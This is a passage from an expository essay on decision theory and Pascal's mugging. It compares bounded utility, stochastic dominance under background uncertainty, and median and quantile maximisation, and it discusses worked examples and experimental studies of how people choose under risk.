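For numbers much smaller than B, this is almost exactly n. For larger numbers it levels off, and it never reaches B. A chance p of any reward therefore adds less than p × B to expected utility, while giving up one life subtracts about 1. So the agent refuses to give up a life for any reward the mugger promises if its probability is below about 1/B. With a cap of ten billion, the deal in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 10^-21 chance of 10^100 lives, is worth at most 10^-11 of a life.

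Bounding utility also resolves Houshalter's complaint that expected utility may not converge. For every hypothesis about a mugger, there may be a less probable one with a far larger payoff, so that the sum never converges. With bounded utility, the expectation always exists because it is an average of numbers between two fixed limits. A commenter who defended bounded utility conceded that convergence is a real problem for unbounded utility functions. The commenter considered two other solutions, excluding the troublesome lotteries from comparison or giving them utilities that are not their expectations, and liked neither.

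The continuity axiom supports the same conclusion. Suppose an agent prefers a game with infinite expected utility to saving 100 people for certain, and prefers saving the 100 to saving nobody. By continuity, there must be some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between saving the 100 and a lottery that gives the game with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. But the lottery's expected utility is infinite for every p above zero, and at p = 0 it saves nobody, so an agent who ranks such games by their expected utility cannot satisfy the axiom.

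Houshalter considered bounded utility in *Against Expected Utility* and rejected it. He imagined a utility function that levels off near 1,000, so that saving 2,000 lives has perhaps 0.001% more utility than saving 1,000. An agent who could save 1,000 people for certain would then refuse a 99% chance of saving 2,000, because the gain in utility is too small to make up for a 1% risk of saving nobody. Houshalter called this the exact opposite of Pascal's mugging. The bound was meant to make the agent ignore very small probabilities, but it made the agent indifferent to large rewards at any probability.

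The commenter replied that the bound was too low, and that refusing is right when the numbers are large enough. The example was a choice between a guaranteed flourishing civilisation of 3↑↑↑3 happy people and a gamble with a 99% chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 happy people and a 1% chance of extinction. Houshalter was inclined to take the gamble but was not sure.

In fact, the height of the cap is not the only thing that matters. With the formula above and a cap of exactly 1,000, saving 1,000 people has utility 632 and saving 2,000 has utility 865. A 99% chance of the latter is worth 856, so the agent accepts the trade that Houshalter's agent refuses. Houshalter's result requires a curve that is already almost flat at 1,000. With this formula, an agent refuses to stake n certain lives on a 99% chance of 2n only when n is more than about 4.6 times the cap:

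| Cap B, in lives | Refuses a 99% chance of doubling the number saved above | Smallest chance for which it would give up one life |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,600 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^10 | 46 billion | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^22 | about 10^-22 |

A cap of ten billion is enough to avoid Houshalter's example in any rescue of people now alive. The agent would still be somewhat cautious about the largest rescues, requiring a 60% chance of saving eight billion people, rather than 50%, before giving up a certain rescue of four billion. A cap of 10^22 would remove that caution, but the agent would then sacrifice one life to take the 10^-21 deal.

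The cap must therefore be well above the largest number of lives the agent wants to treat proportionally, and below the reciprocal of the smallest probability it is willing to act on. A cap can easily meet both conditions if the agent is concerned with people alive today, but no cap meets both if the agent wants to treat 10^52 future lives proportionally, a number Tarsney quotes from Bostrom's work on existential risk, and also to ignore chances of 10^-21.

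The formula also handles threats badly, because it has a ceiling but no floor, and the utility of losing n lives falls exponentially as n grows. Yudkowsky's original mugger threatened to kill people, and an agent with this function would give in even more readily than one that simply counted lives. Adding a floor solves that problem but brings back another of Houshalter's objections, that an agent near its limit stops caring about saving more people. With only a ceiling, the objection fails because every life already saved shrinks all further gains and losses by the same factor, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged. With both limits, an agent near the top gains almost nothing from saving one more life but could still lose nearly the whole range, so it would give in to threats much less likely than 1 in B.

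Houshalter concluded that no change to the utility function can work, because the function does not depend on probability. This is correct if the aim is to ignore small probabilities as such. An agent with a cap of ten billion would still give up six lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion. But the counterexample does not show that expected utility forces agents either to pay muggers or to refuse excellent odds of saving 2,000 people, since an agent with a moderately high cap does neither.

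### Noise that makes one lottery dominate another

Agents have less freedom to choose f than it seems if they are uncertain about things their choice does not affect. Two papers independently developed this argument, which assumes only that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated lottery. It does not require the independence axiom or a long run of bets.

Tarsney illustrates the principle of stochastic dominance with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. One pays 1 dollar on heads, and the other pays 2 dollars on tails. The first ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the second stochastically dominates it, because it has the same chance of paying at least 1 dollar and a higher chance of paying at least 2. Tarsney regards the principle as almost uncontroversial, and the best-known alternatives to expected utility satisfy it.

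Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved the main result. Let X and Y be lotteries with finite expectations. If X has the higher expectation, there is some random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. No such Z exists unless X has the higher expectation. For example, Z could be the uncertain value of the agent's house, which is part of the agent's wealth whichever bet it takes.

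The proof starts from the area between the two distribution functions:

E[X] − E[Y] = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) dt.

X dominates Y if F_X is never above F_Y and is somewhere below it. A higher expectation guarantees only that F_X is lower on balance. Adding Z replaces the gap at each point with a weighted average of the gaps around it:

F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) f_Z(s − t) dt,

where f_Z is the density of Z. If f_Z is nearly flat over the range where X and Y differ, the weights are nearly equal and the average has the same sign as the total area, which is positive. The hard part is to find a Z for which this is true at every s, including values far out in the tails.

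In Tarsney's simplest example, a gamble saves two lives with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses one, and the alternative is to do nothing. Let Z be the number of lives saved for reasons unrelated to the choice. The gamble raises the total to at least s if it succeeds and Z is below s by at most two. It brings the total below s if it fails and Z is at least s but less than s + 1. The gamble therefore dominates doing nothing if, for every s, Z is more likely to lie in the two units below s than in the one unit above it.

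This condition is easy to satisfy above the peak of the distribution, where the density falls as s rises. Below the peak, the single unit above s is denser than the two below, so the condition holds only if the difference is small enough. The density of a Laplace distribution falls by a constant proportion with each unit of distance from the centre. If the noise has this distribution, a standard deviation of about three lives is enough for the gamble to dominate.

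Normally distributed noise is never enough, because its density falls by a larger and larger proportion with each step away from the mean. With a standard deviation of 100 lives, the condition fails only for totals more than 48 standard deviations below the mean, which have a combined probability of about 10^-505. But dominance requires the condition to hold at every amount, however improbable. Pomatto and colleagues therefore construct Z from normal noise mixed with a small amount of noise with thicker tails.

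They also calculated how large the noise has to be. For an even chance of winning 12 dollars or losing 10, they found suitable noise with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars, 99% of which came from a normal distribution. They consider this comparable to ordinary risks such as unemployment or changes in house prices. The required size depends greatly on the shape of the noise, and Laplace noise would need a standard deviation of only about 85 dollars.

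If two lotteries have equal expectations, adding noise cannot make either dominate the other. But Pomatto and colleagues showed that if one has a lower variance, suitable noise makes every agent with an increasing and concave utility function prefer it. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends the result to lotteries that agree in further moments. Pomatto and colleagues also applied their main theorem to additive rules, which value a sum of independent lotteries at the sum of their separate values. They showed that expected value is essentially the only additive rule that respects dominance when all moments are finite.

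### Tiny probabilities under background uncertainty

Tarsney applied the idea to agents who care about the total amount of value in the world. Such agents don't know how much value there is apart from what they add, and this unknown amount corresponds to Z. Tarsney proposed that an option is permissible if and only if no other option dominates it, a view he calls radically revisionary. Without background uncertainty, this rule would permit almost anything, including choosing the 51% chance of saving 10 people over the 50% chance of saving 1,000. With enough background uncertainty, it comes close to requiring agents to maximise expected value.

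He took Laplace noise with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre, and varied the gamble. There is always an even chance of causing one death. There is a chance p of saving some number of people, and otherwise nothing happens. The last row of the table extends his calculation to a larger rescue:

| People saved if the gamble succeeds | Expected value favours it when p exceeds | It dominates doing nothing when p exceeds |
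|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 2 billion | 2.5 × 10^-10 | 0.0030 |

For the modest gamble, dominance is almost as demanding as expected value. For the other two it is much less demanding, and saving more people beyond a certain number makes no difference. Tarsney proved that there is always a probability below which no reward can make such a gamble dominant. If the alternative is to save s lives for certain, this threshold is roughly s divided by the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) of the background uncertainty. With ten certain lives and an interquartile range of a billion, the threshold is about 10^-8.

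An agent who follows Tarsney's rule can therefore refuse a mugger whose promise is improbable enough. The threshold depends on how uncertain the agent is about everything else. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is enormous. About 10^11 people have lived so far, and we can't say whether their lives were good on average. The universe may also contain a vast and unknown number of other creatures.

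Tarsney also argues that the tails are thick. One of his reasons is that an agent who isn't sure which distribution is right should average over several, and the average has a tail as thick as the thickest among them. Another is that a cautious prior used by cosmologists makes the probability density of a universe of volume V proportional to V^(−5/3), which declines much more slowly than an exponential. With a tail this thick, the expected volume is infinite, so total value may have no expectation even though dominance still ranks the options. Tarsney offers little on the possibility that the universe is infinite.

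With background uncertainty this wide, the threshold may be too low to protect much against Pascalian gambles. Bostrom's mugger asks for a wallet worth one happy day and has a 10^-16 chance of delivering 10^18 happy days. Humans alone have lived about 10^15 days in total, if they lived for 10,000 days on average. Adding animals and other planets could easily raise the uncertainty to 10^17 days. If it follows a Laplace distribution on that scale, handing over the wallet dominates keeping it. Tarsney acknowledges that his view may require some gambles that look Pascalian. He argues that this would be an important discovery, because the case for respecting dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles.

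The reply is persuasive for agents who care about the total, but it has no force for those who care only about the effects of the choice at hand. Tarsney argues, however, that some of the reasoning extends to people who care only about their family, village or nation. Agents who care about the total can't avoid this conclusion by bounding their utility. An agent with bounded utility still prefers whatever dominates, so if it applies its utility function to all the value in the world, wide background uncertainty can lead it to pay a mugger it would refuse if it considered the deal alone.

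The same argument applies to quantile rules. If one lottery stochastically dominates another, each of its quantiles is at least as high, so neither the median nor a mean of quantiles can rank it lower. When the noise that Pomatto and colleagues construct is added to both lotteries, the one with the higher expected value has a strictly lower distribution function everywhere. Each of its quantiles is therefore strictly higher, so these rules must agree with expected value and rank it higher.

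In practice, much less noise than that is enough for these rules, because they depend only on certain points of the distribution. The rescue team's plan saves 16 people at the median and 38 on average, so a team that maximises the median would rather save 30 for certain. Suppose the number of people saved elsewhere is normally distributed. If its standard deviation is more than about 33, the plan gives a higher median total than saving 30 for certain. With a standard deviation of 100, the plan adds about 37 to the median, close to the 38 it adds to the expectation.

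Anyone who adopts the median rule to escape Pascal's mugging has a reason to decide which quantity to take the median of. An agent who applies the rule to the wallet alone refuses the deal, because the median result is the loss of one day. But if the agent applies it to all the value in the world, with the Laplace uncertainty of 10^17 days, the mugger's promise raises the median by about ten days and giving up the wallet lowers it by only one, so the agent would hand over the wallet.

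## Maximising the median or another single quantile

Under the median rule, an agent chooses the lottery with the highest median, Q(0.5), of whatever quantity it applies the rule to. An agent could instead rank lotteries by another quantile Q(τ), where τ is any number from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.25, for example, it compares lower quartiles. Charles Manski examined such agents in 1988, and Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, worked out exactly what properties their preferences must have.

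An agent with τ = 0 compares only the worst possible outcomes (the maximin rule), and an agent with τ = 1 compares only the best. Rostek remarks that maximin agents would not invest or drive. The lower an agent's τ, the more cautious it is. The rescue team's plan saves nobody with probability 0.2, 16 people with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. An agent prefers this plan to saving a guaranteed 30 people only if its τ is above 0.7.

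### Rostek's axioms

Rostek followed the statistician Leonard Savage in not taking probabilities as given. Her starting point is the agent's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. She assumes five axioms, which in slightly simplified form are:

- Ordering: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
- Pivotal monotonicity: every act has a pivotal event, and the act is exactly as good as its outcome in that event. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference, provided that the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it.
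- Comparative probability: if the agent would rather receive the better of two outcomes in event E than in event F, no change to what happens outside E and F makes it strictly prefer the opposite.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent prefers some act to some other act.
- Event continuity: the states can be divided into events so small that adding any one of them to a bet does not overturn a strict preference.

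Apart from a technical condition on the set of outcomes, an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks acts by Q(τ) for some τ and some assignment of probabilities. The τ is unique, and so is the assignment of probabilities unless τ is 0 or 1.

For a median maximiser, the pivotal event in the rescue plan is the one in which it saves 16 people. The agent values the plan exactly as much as saving 16 people for certain, and raising the plan's worst outcome to 15 people saved would not change that. Unlike an expected utility maximiser, a quantile maximiser always values a lottery at one of its possible outcomes.

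The hardest part of Rostek's proof is recovering the agent's probabilities. Savage's method is to offer the same prize on either of two events and see which bet the agent prefers. This fails for a median maximiser when the events have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, because both bets have a median payoff of zero. Rostek's solution is, in essence, to let both bets also pay in some other event with a probability of, say, 0.25. The chances of winning are then 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent prefers the bet on the more likely event.

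### Why only the order of outcomes matters

If u is any continuous and increasing utility function, then

Q_τ[u(X)] = u(Q_τ[X]).

The median number of lives the plan saves is 16, for example, and the median of the square root of that number is 4. A quantile maximiser therefore makes the same choices whichever increasing function of lives saved it uses to measure value. One agent may think that saving a million people is a million times as good as saving one, and another may think it is only slightly better, but if both maximise the median, they will always make the same choices.

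Maximising a quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes, which is an advantage when outcomes have no natural numerical values, as with careers or school grades. According to Rostek, Christopher Chambers proved in 2009 that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just the order of outcomes and never rank a stochastically dominated lottery above one that dominates it.

But an agent who looks only at the order of outcomes cannot weigh the size of a gain against the size of a loss. A median maximiser would prefer a 51% chance of saving 31 people and a 49% chance of saving nobody to saving 30 for certain. Rostek herself advises against quantile maximisation where the spread of outcomes matters, because the rule gives an agent no reason to diversify.

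She also gives an example in which it is useful to ignore how extreme the extreme values are. A government asks citizens how dense a highway network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and builds either the mean or the median of their answers. Each citizen's ideal density is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If the government uses the mean of ten citizens' answers, someone who wants 0.52 should answer 0.7, because the other nine answers average 0.5 in expectation. Anyone who wants 0.55 or more should answer 1. If the government uses the median, nobody gains by exaggerating. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare at every population size, even though welfare was the sum of the citizens' utilities.

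Like these citizens, Pascal's mugger exploits the mean by naming a more extreme number. A median maximiser is immune to this, but it also ignores extreme outcomes that are real. A commenter on Armstrong's post described this indifference to outliers as a drawback that comes with the median's robustness, and doubted that it was advisable when making choices.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms that fail

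Armstrong noted that the median satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates continuity and independence. Suppose an agent prefers saving 100 people to saving 30, and saving 30 to saving nobody. Continuity then requires a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between saving 30 for certain and a lottery that saves 100 with probability p and nobody otherwise. But the median of that lottery is 0 when p is at most 0.5 and 100 when p is higher, so no p makes an agent that maximises the median indifferent.

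The failure of independence is more serious. A median maximiser prefers saving 30 people for certain to trying the rescue plan, which has a median of 16. Now suppose that someone will first toss a coin. On heads, the team saves 100 people whatever it chose. On tails, it gets what it chose:

| Choice for tails | Saves 0 | Saves 16 | Saves 30 | Saves 100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people for certain | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
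| The rescue plan | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 | 100 |

Before the toss, the agent now prefers the plan. If the coin lands tails, it will wish it had chosen the certain rescue, although it has learned nothing new about either option. Houshalter and Armstrong proposed choosing a single policy to avoid such inconsistency.

The debate about independence in the comments on Armstrong's post began with a misunderstanding. One commenter illustrated a violation of the axiom with a diner who chooses ice cream over cake but switches to cake on learning that there is also fruit. This violates a different principle, which the median rule satisfies because adding an option does not change the medians of the others. In another commenter's corrected version, the diner chooses ice cream but switches to cake on hearing that there is a 50% chance that the kitchen has run out of both desserts.

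### Winning most often is a different rule

Houshalter's reason for the median in *Against Expected Utility* is that it "does the best the most". The three lotteries that earlier counted against this reason were independent and had different medians. The following three depend on the same three equally likely states, and all have a median of 2:

| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
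| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Y beats X in states 1 and 2, Z beats Y in states 1 and 3, and X beats Z in states 2 and 3. An agent who prefers whichever lottery wins in more states will therefore prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Yet each lottery pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so all three have the same quantiles. How often one lottery beats another depends on how their payoffs match up across the states, and quantiles don't measure that.

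Requiring a larger majority does not remove the cycle. With 100 equally likely states, let the first lottery pay 1 in state 1, 2 in state 2 and so on up to 100. Each new lottery pays 1 in the state where the last one paid 100, and one more than the last in the other 99 states. After 99 exchanges, the agent holds a lottery that pays one less than the original in 99 states.

A median maximiser can also choose the option that usually does worse. Suppose that in three equally likely states, plan A saves 10, 20 and 30 people respectively, and plan B saves 11, 21 and 0. The median is 20 for A and 11 for B, so a median maximiser chooses A, although B saves more people in two of the three states. One defender of the median wrote under Armstrong's post that maximising it gives the best possible outcome more than half the time, which this example disproves.

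The two rules agree when one of the options is certain. If that option yields 30, a lottery has a higher median exactly when it has a better than even chance of yielding more than 30. Discussions of Pascal's mugging usually compare a gamble with keeping one's money, so the difference between the rules is easy to overlook.

A weaker claim is true in general. If m is the highest median available, an agent who chooses a lottery with that median has at least an even chance of getting m or more, and no other option gives it a better than even chance of getting more than m. Some agents might reasonably want this, but the claim is as true of one bet as of a million, so it does not depend on N being finite. Similar claims are true of every other quantile. For example, an agent who maximises Q(0.25) gets the lottery with the highest amount that it has at least a 75% chance of reaching. Houshalter's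 aim of not sacrificing most possible worlds for the sake of a very few does not single out the median.

### Seat belts, ponies and house insurance

Houshalter expected the median to be close to the expectation in most situations. Armstrong gave a bound that partly supports this. A lottery's mean and median never differ by more than its mean absolute deviation (the average distance of its outcomes from the mean), which is never more than the standard deviation. For the rescue plan, the mean is 22 above the median, the mean absolute deviation is 37.2 and the standard deviation is about 41. The bound guarantees close agreement only when the outcomes are not very spread out. The difficult cases for the median are those where an unlikely outcome is much better or worse than the rest.

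Armstrong's own example is a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt, which is a slight nuisance. Suppose an unbelted driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on each trip, the belt would prevent this, and the driver will make 40,000 trips. Someone who never wears the belt has about a 33% chance of dying in a car. Since that is less than half, the median outcome is to survive without the nuisance, so a median maximiser never wears the belt. Armstrong called this result ridiculous, but argued that a median maximiser would avoid it by considering all the decisions of a lifetime together instead of seat belts in isolation.

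A commenter proposed a policy with three possible outcomes: the agent gets one pony, it gets two ponies, or the universe is turned into paperclips. If these are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony. An agent who likes ponies and maximises the median therefore prefers this policy to having no ponies. It would still do so at any probability of destroying the universe below one half.

The median also does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. In another example from the thread, one policy has a 49% chance of death and another has a 49% chance of a light injury, and they are otherwise the same. The injury policy stochastically dominates the other, but a median maximiser is indifferent between them. Breaking ties in favour of the dominant option would fix this case, but the agent would still reject the injury policy if it made the other 51% of outcomes even slightly worse.

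One commenter concluded that house insurance is worth nothing to a median maximiser. A serious fire leaves the owner in the bottom half of outcomes with or without insurance. The payout improves a bad outcome but does not raise the median, while the premium lowers it. Rostek's model of prescription-drug insurance has a similar implication. Every contract in the model has a fair price, so risk-averse expected utility maximisers all insure fully. Among quantile maximisers, only those with τ = 0 insure fully, and some buy no insurance.

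Choosing a lower quantile does not solve the problem. Suppose a fire would destroy a house worth 300,000 dollars, and the owner faces no other risks. The table gives the most that the owner would pay for full cover:

| What the owner maximises | 0.1% chance of fire | 1% chance of fire | 10% chance of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Q(0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q(0.05) | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
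| Q(0.005) | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

A quantile maximiser will pay nothing to remove a risk with probability below τ, but almost the full loss to remove one with probability above τ. The owner who maximises Q(0.005) would pay 299,999 dollars to avoid a 1% chance of losing 300,000. Banks that use Value at Risk, a low quantile of their returns, have a similar threshold.

Other uncertainty about the owner's wealth makes these results less extreme, as it did for the rescue team. If the rest of the owner's wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars, a 1% risk of fire lowers the median by about 630 dollars, so an owner who maximises the median would pay up to that much for full cover. With a standard deviation of 300,000 dollars, the owner would pay up to about 2,600, which is close to the expected loss of 3,000. But an insurer has to charge more than 3,000 to cover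 its claims, so the owner would turn the policy down. With the smaller standard deviation, the owner would pay no more than about 630 dollars even if the house were worth 3 million and the expected loss were 30,000.

### The same reason for refusing the mugger and the seat belt

One commenter used the seat belt to attack the main argument for the median, which is that a median maximiser refuses Pascal's mugger. In both cases, the agent can accept a small, certain loss for a small chance of making a large difference. If each decision is taken alone, the median can't distinguish the two cases, so the agent refuses in both. Yet it is right to fasten the belt and, the commenter thought, right to refuse the mugger. The median maximiser's refusal is therefore unrelated to whatever makes refusing the mugger correct. The commenter added that a rule that answered at random would also reject the mugger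 about half the time.

This objection succeeds against maximising the median in single decisions. The chance of a fatal accident in the example is 1 in 100,000, while Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10^-16. A plausible reason for treating the two cases differently has to rest on this gap or on another difference, such as the evidence for each probability. But a median maximiser ignores any probability below one half. Another commenter observed that such an agent might not pay a mugger even a dollar to spare its mother if it couldn't see the gun.

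An agent can get both answers right by using a very low quantile. If τ is one in a million, the unbelted driver's Q(τ) is death, so the agent fastens the belt. The mugger's promise is far too unlikely to affect Q(τ), so the agent keeps its wallet. But this agent is nearly as cautious as a maximin agent. It would refuse to travel if the risk of death with a belt were more than one in a million per trip. It would also turn down a ticket that costs $1 and has a 99.999% chance of paying $1 million, because the chance of losing the dollar is ten times τ.

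Armstrong accepted that maximising the median gives bad answers to isolated problems. The commenter rejected the rule for that reason, since a rule that fails on easy problems is unlikely to do well on hard ones. Armstrong argued that an agent never faces isolated problems, so critics should look for mistakes that a median maximiser would make over a whole life.

### Whether people maximise quantiles

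*Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose in this way in an experiment with 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Each student first made 242 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid 6 or 10 dollars. Lottery B paid 2 or 16 dollars in half the choices and 2 or 24 dollars in the other half. The probabilities varied in steps of 0.1. A quantile maximiser should choose the same way in both halves, because B's larger prize is the highest on offer whether it is 16 or 24 dollars.

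De Castro and colleagues fitted two one-parameter models to each student's choices. One was expected utility, with a utility of x^γ for x dollars, and the other was maximisation of the τ-quantile. Depending on the cut-off used to turn the models' probabilities into predictions, the quantile model was more accurate for 19 to 25 students and expected utility was more accurate for 35 to 40. The average difference in accuracy was less than one percentage point. The average estimate of τ was 0.42, and about 80% of the estimates were between 0.3 and 0.6.

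The change in the highest prize gives some support to the quantile model. When the prize rose from 16 to 24 dollars, the average estimate of γ fell from 1.04 to 0.86 for men and from 0.96 to 0.77 for women, so a single utility function of this form does not fit both halves well. The average estimates of τ barely changed. But x^γ is only one possible utility function, and de Castro and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible one might fit better.

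In the second part, the students chose one of six rules for a computer to follow on their behalf. Three were expected utility rules, which maximised the average of the earnings, of their square root or of their square. The other three were quantile rules, which maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. The students made this choice eight times, with different prizes each time, and between 38% and 56% of them picked a quantile rule on each occasion. Nineteen students picked quantile rules at least five times, and 29 picked expected utility rules that often.

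This is weaker evidence than it seems. If all 61 students had chosen at random, about 22 would have picked quantile rules at least five times, because half of the rules on the menu were quantile rules. The stricter threshold of seven picks is more informative. Ten students met it for quantile rules and 12 for expected utility rules, whereas random choice would produce about two of each. So perhaps one student in six had a stable preference for quantile rules. The experiment also used probabilities in steps of 0.1 and prizes of less than 30 dollars, so it is a poor guide to how people treat very small chances of enormous outcomes.

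The St Petersburg game comes closer to such cases. Hayden and Platt's *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2009) uses a version whose lowest prize is 1 dollar instead of 2. Q(0.5) is then 1 dollar, but the paper puts the median at 1.50 dollars, the midpoint between 1 and 2 dollars.

They gave 20 students at Duke University 5 or 10 dollars one week in advance, so that the students would feel they were gambling with their own money. The students then bid for one real game in an auction, and the median bid was 1.75 dollars. Another 220 people made hypothetical bids, with a median of 1.50 dollars, but only seven bid exactly that amount. The most common bids were 1 dollar, from 68 people, and 2 dollars, from 43. About a quarter bid more than 2 dollars, and the highest bid was 50,000 dollars.

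Hayden and Platt then changed the lowest prize to 1 cent, 50 cents or 4 dollars, and bids rose or fell in proportion. When they capped the game at 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses, its expected value ranged from 2.50 to 8.50 dollars, but the median bid was always 1.50 or 2 dollars. Both results fit the hypothesis that people bid the median. They thought the proportional bids were also evidence against diminishing utility, which should make people bid more relative to the stakes when the stakes are small.

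That argument does not exclude every form of diminishing utility. If someone's utility is the logarithm of the prize, rather than of their total wealth, the game is worth twice its lowest prize whatever the stakes. With this utility, the shortened games are worth between 1.83 and 2 dollars. These predictions are nearly as close to the bids as the median is, so we cannot tell from the results whether people maximise a median or an expected utility of this kind.

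A rival explanation is that people use a rule of thumb. In *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989) had experts and novices bid for several versions of the game. The bids fitted what the psychologist Michel Treisman had called the expectation heuristic, in which people estimate when the first heads will come and bid what the game would pay at that point. On average, the first heads comes on the second toss, which pays 2 dollars in Hayden and Platt's version, and 2 dollars was the second most common bid.

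## The mean of quantiles

The median rule uses only one point of a distribution. Armstrong suggested averaging three points instead: the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. He thought the average would keep the features he liked in the median and would probably be closer to the mean. The quartiles of the rescue team's plan are 16, 16 and 100, so the average is 44. This is higher than the expected value of 38, but closer to it than the median of 16. The quartile rule gives the best outcome a weight of one third, slightly more than its probability of 0.3, and gives the worst outcome no weight.

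Armstrong then extended the idea from quartiles to any number of evenly spaced quantiles:

M_n = [Q(1/n) + Q(2/n) + ... + Q((n − 1)/n)] / (n − 1).

M_2 is the median and M_4 is the average of the quartiles. The table applies the formula to the rescue plan and to a simpler lottery that saves 100 people with probability 0.1 and otherwise nobody:

| n | 10% chance of saving 100 | Rescue plan |
|---|---|---|
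| 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 | 31.1 |
| 20 | 5.26 | 34.7 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 37.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 37.9 |
| Expected value | 10 | 38 |

For the simpler lottery, Q(t) is 0 for every t up to 0.9 and 100 above that. When n is 10, the highest quantile in the average is Q(0.9), which is still 0. When n is 20, Q(0.95) is 100 and the other 18 quantiles are 0, so M_20 is 100/19. In general, if a lottery pays b with probability p and otherwise nothing, then

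M_n = b × (⌈np⌉ − 1) / (n − 1),

where ⌈np⌉ is np rounded up to a whole number.

A larger n does not always bring M_n closer to the mean. For the 10% lottery, M_11 is exactly 10, M_20 is 5.26 and M_21 is 10 again. An agent who could instead save 8 people for certain would take the lottery if n were 11 or 21 but not if n were 10 or 20. Similarly, M_6 for the rescue plan is 29.6, so a team using n = 6 would rather save 30 people for certain, but teams using 4, 5 or 7 would try the plan. These reversals depend only on where the quantiles happen to fall, which does not seem like a good reason to change a decision.

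### Why M_n approaches the mean

Armstrong suspected that M_n tends to the mean as n increases, if the lottery has a mean. A commenter called gjm replied that the sum of the quantiles, divided by n, is a Riemann sum for the area under Q, which means it approximates that area with rectangles of width 1/n. The area equals the lottery's mean because, if t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Q(t) has the same distribution as the lottery's payoff.

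This settles the question if the payoffs have an upper and a lower limit. Otherwise Q can grow without limit near 0 or 1, and Riemann sums do not always approach the area under an unbounded function. *Improper integrals and Riemann sums* (Kovács, 2003) gives simple counterexamples. One is zero everywhere between 0 and 1 except at the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, where it is 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The area under it is zero, since single points have no width. But when the rectangles have width 1/n, the first one has height n² and area n, so the sum grows without limit as n increases.

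A quantile function cannot have isolated spikes like these, because it never decreases as t increases. This is enough to complete the proof. Take any k from 1 to n − 1. Q(k/n) is at least as high as Q anywhere in the strip of width 1/n to its left, and no higher than Q anywhere in the strip to its right. The rectangle with height Q(k/n) and width 1/n therefore has an area between the areas under Q in those two strips. Adding up the rectangles gives

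∫ Q(t) dt from 0 to 1 − 1/n ≤ [Q(1/n) + ... + Q((n − 1)/n)] / n ≤ ∫ Q(t) dt from 1/n to 1.

If the lottery has a finite mean, both integrals approach the whole area under Q as n grows, so the expression between them approaches the mean. M_n is that expression multiplied by n/(n − 1), which approaches 1, so M_n also approaches the mean.

The two integrals differ by the area under Q in the last strip minus the area in the first. If every payoff lies between a and b, the difference is at most (b − a)/n. For the rescue plan and n = 100, this bound is one life. Convergence is much slower when the mean depends on a rare prize. A ticket that costs 1 dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 2 million dollars has an expected profit of 1 dollar, but M_n is a loss of 1 dollar for every n up to a million.

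If no payoff is negative and the mean is infinite, the lower bound grows without limit, and so does M_n. Armstrong also asked about distributions with no mean at all, such as the Cauchy distribution, but the bounds do not help there because both are infinite.

### The cut-off at 1/n

The formula for a single prize shows that a prize with probability 1/n or less does not affect M_n, however large it is. Once the probability is above 1/n, at least one quantile in the average equals the prize, so M_n grows without limit in proportion to the size of the prize. The cut-off for losses is similar, except that a loss with probability exactly 1/n does count, because Q takes the smallest amount when there is a tie.

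The cut-off applies to the probability that the lottery pays a given amount or more, not to the probability of each outcome separately. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 different prizes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each prize's probability is far below the cut-off for n = 100, but the chance of winning some prize is 10%, so nine of the 99 quantiles fall among the prizes.

House insurance shows how much M_n improves on a single quantile. An owner who maximised a single quantile would pay either nothing or almost the full value of the house to remove a risk of fire. For a house worth 300,000 dollars and no other risks, the most that an owner would pay for full cover is as follows:

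| What the owner maximises | 0.1% chance of fire | 1% chance of fire | 10% chance of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| M_4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M_10 | 0 | 0 | 33,333 |
| M_100 | 0 | 3,030 | 30,303 |
| M_1000 | 300 | 3,003 | 30,030 |

Above the cut-off, the owner pays close to the expected loss, but the change at the cut-off is still abrupt. An owner who maximises M_100 would pay 3,030 dollars to remove a 1% chance of fire and nothing to remove a 0.99% chance.

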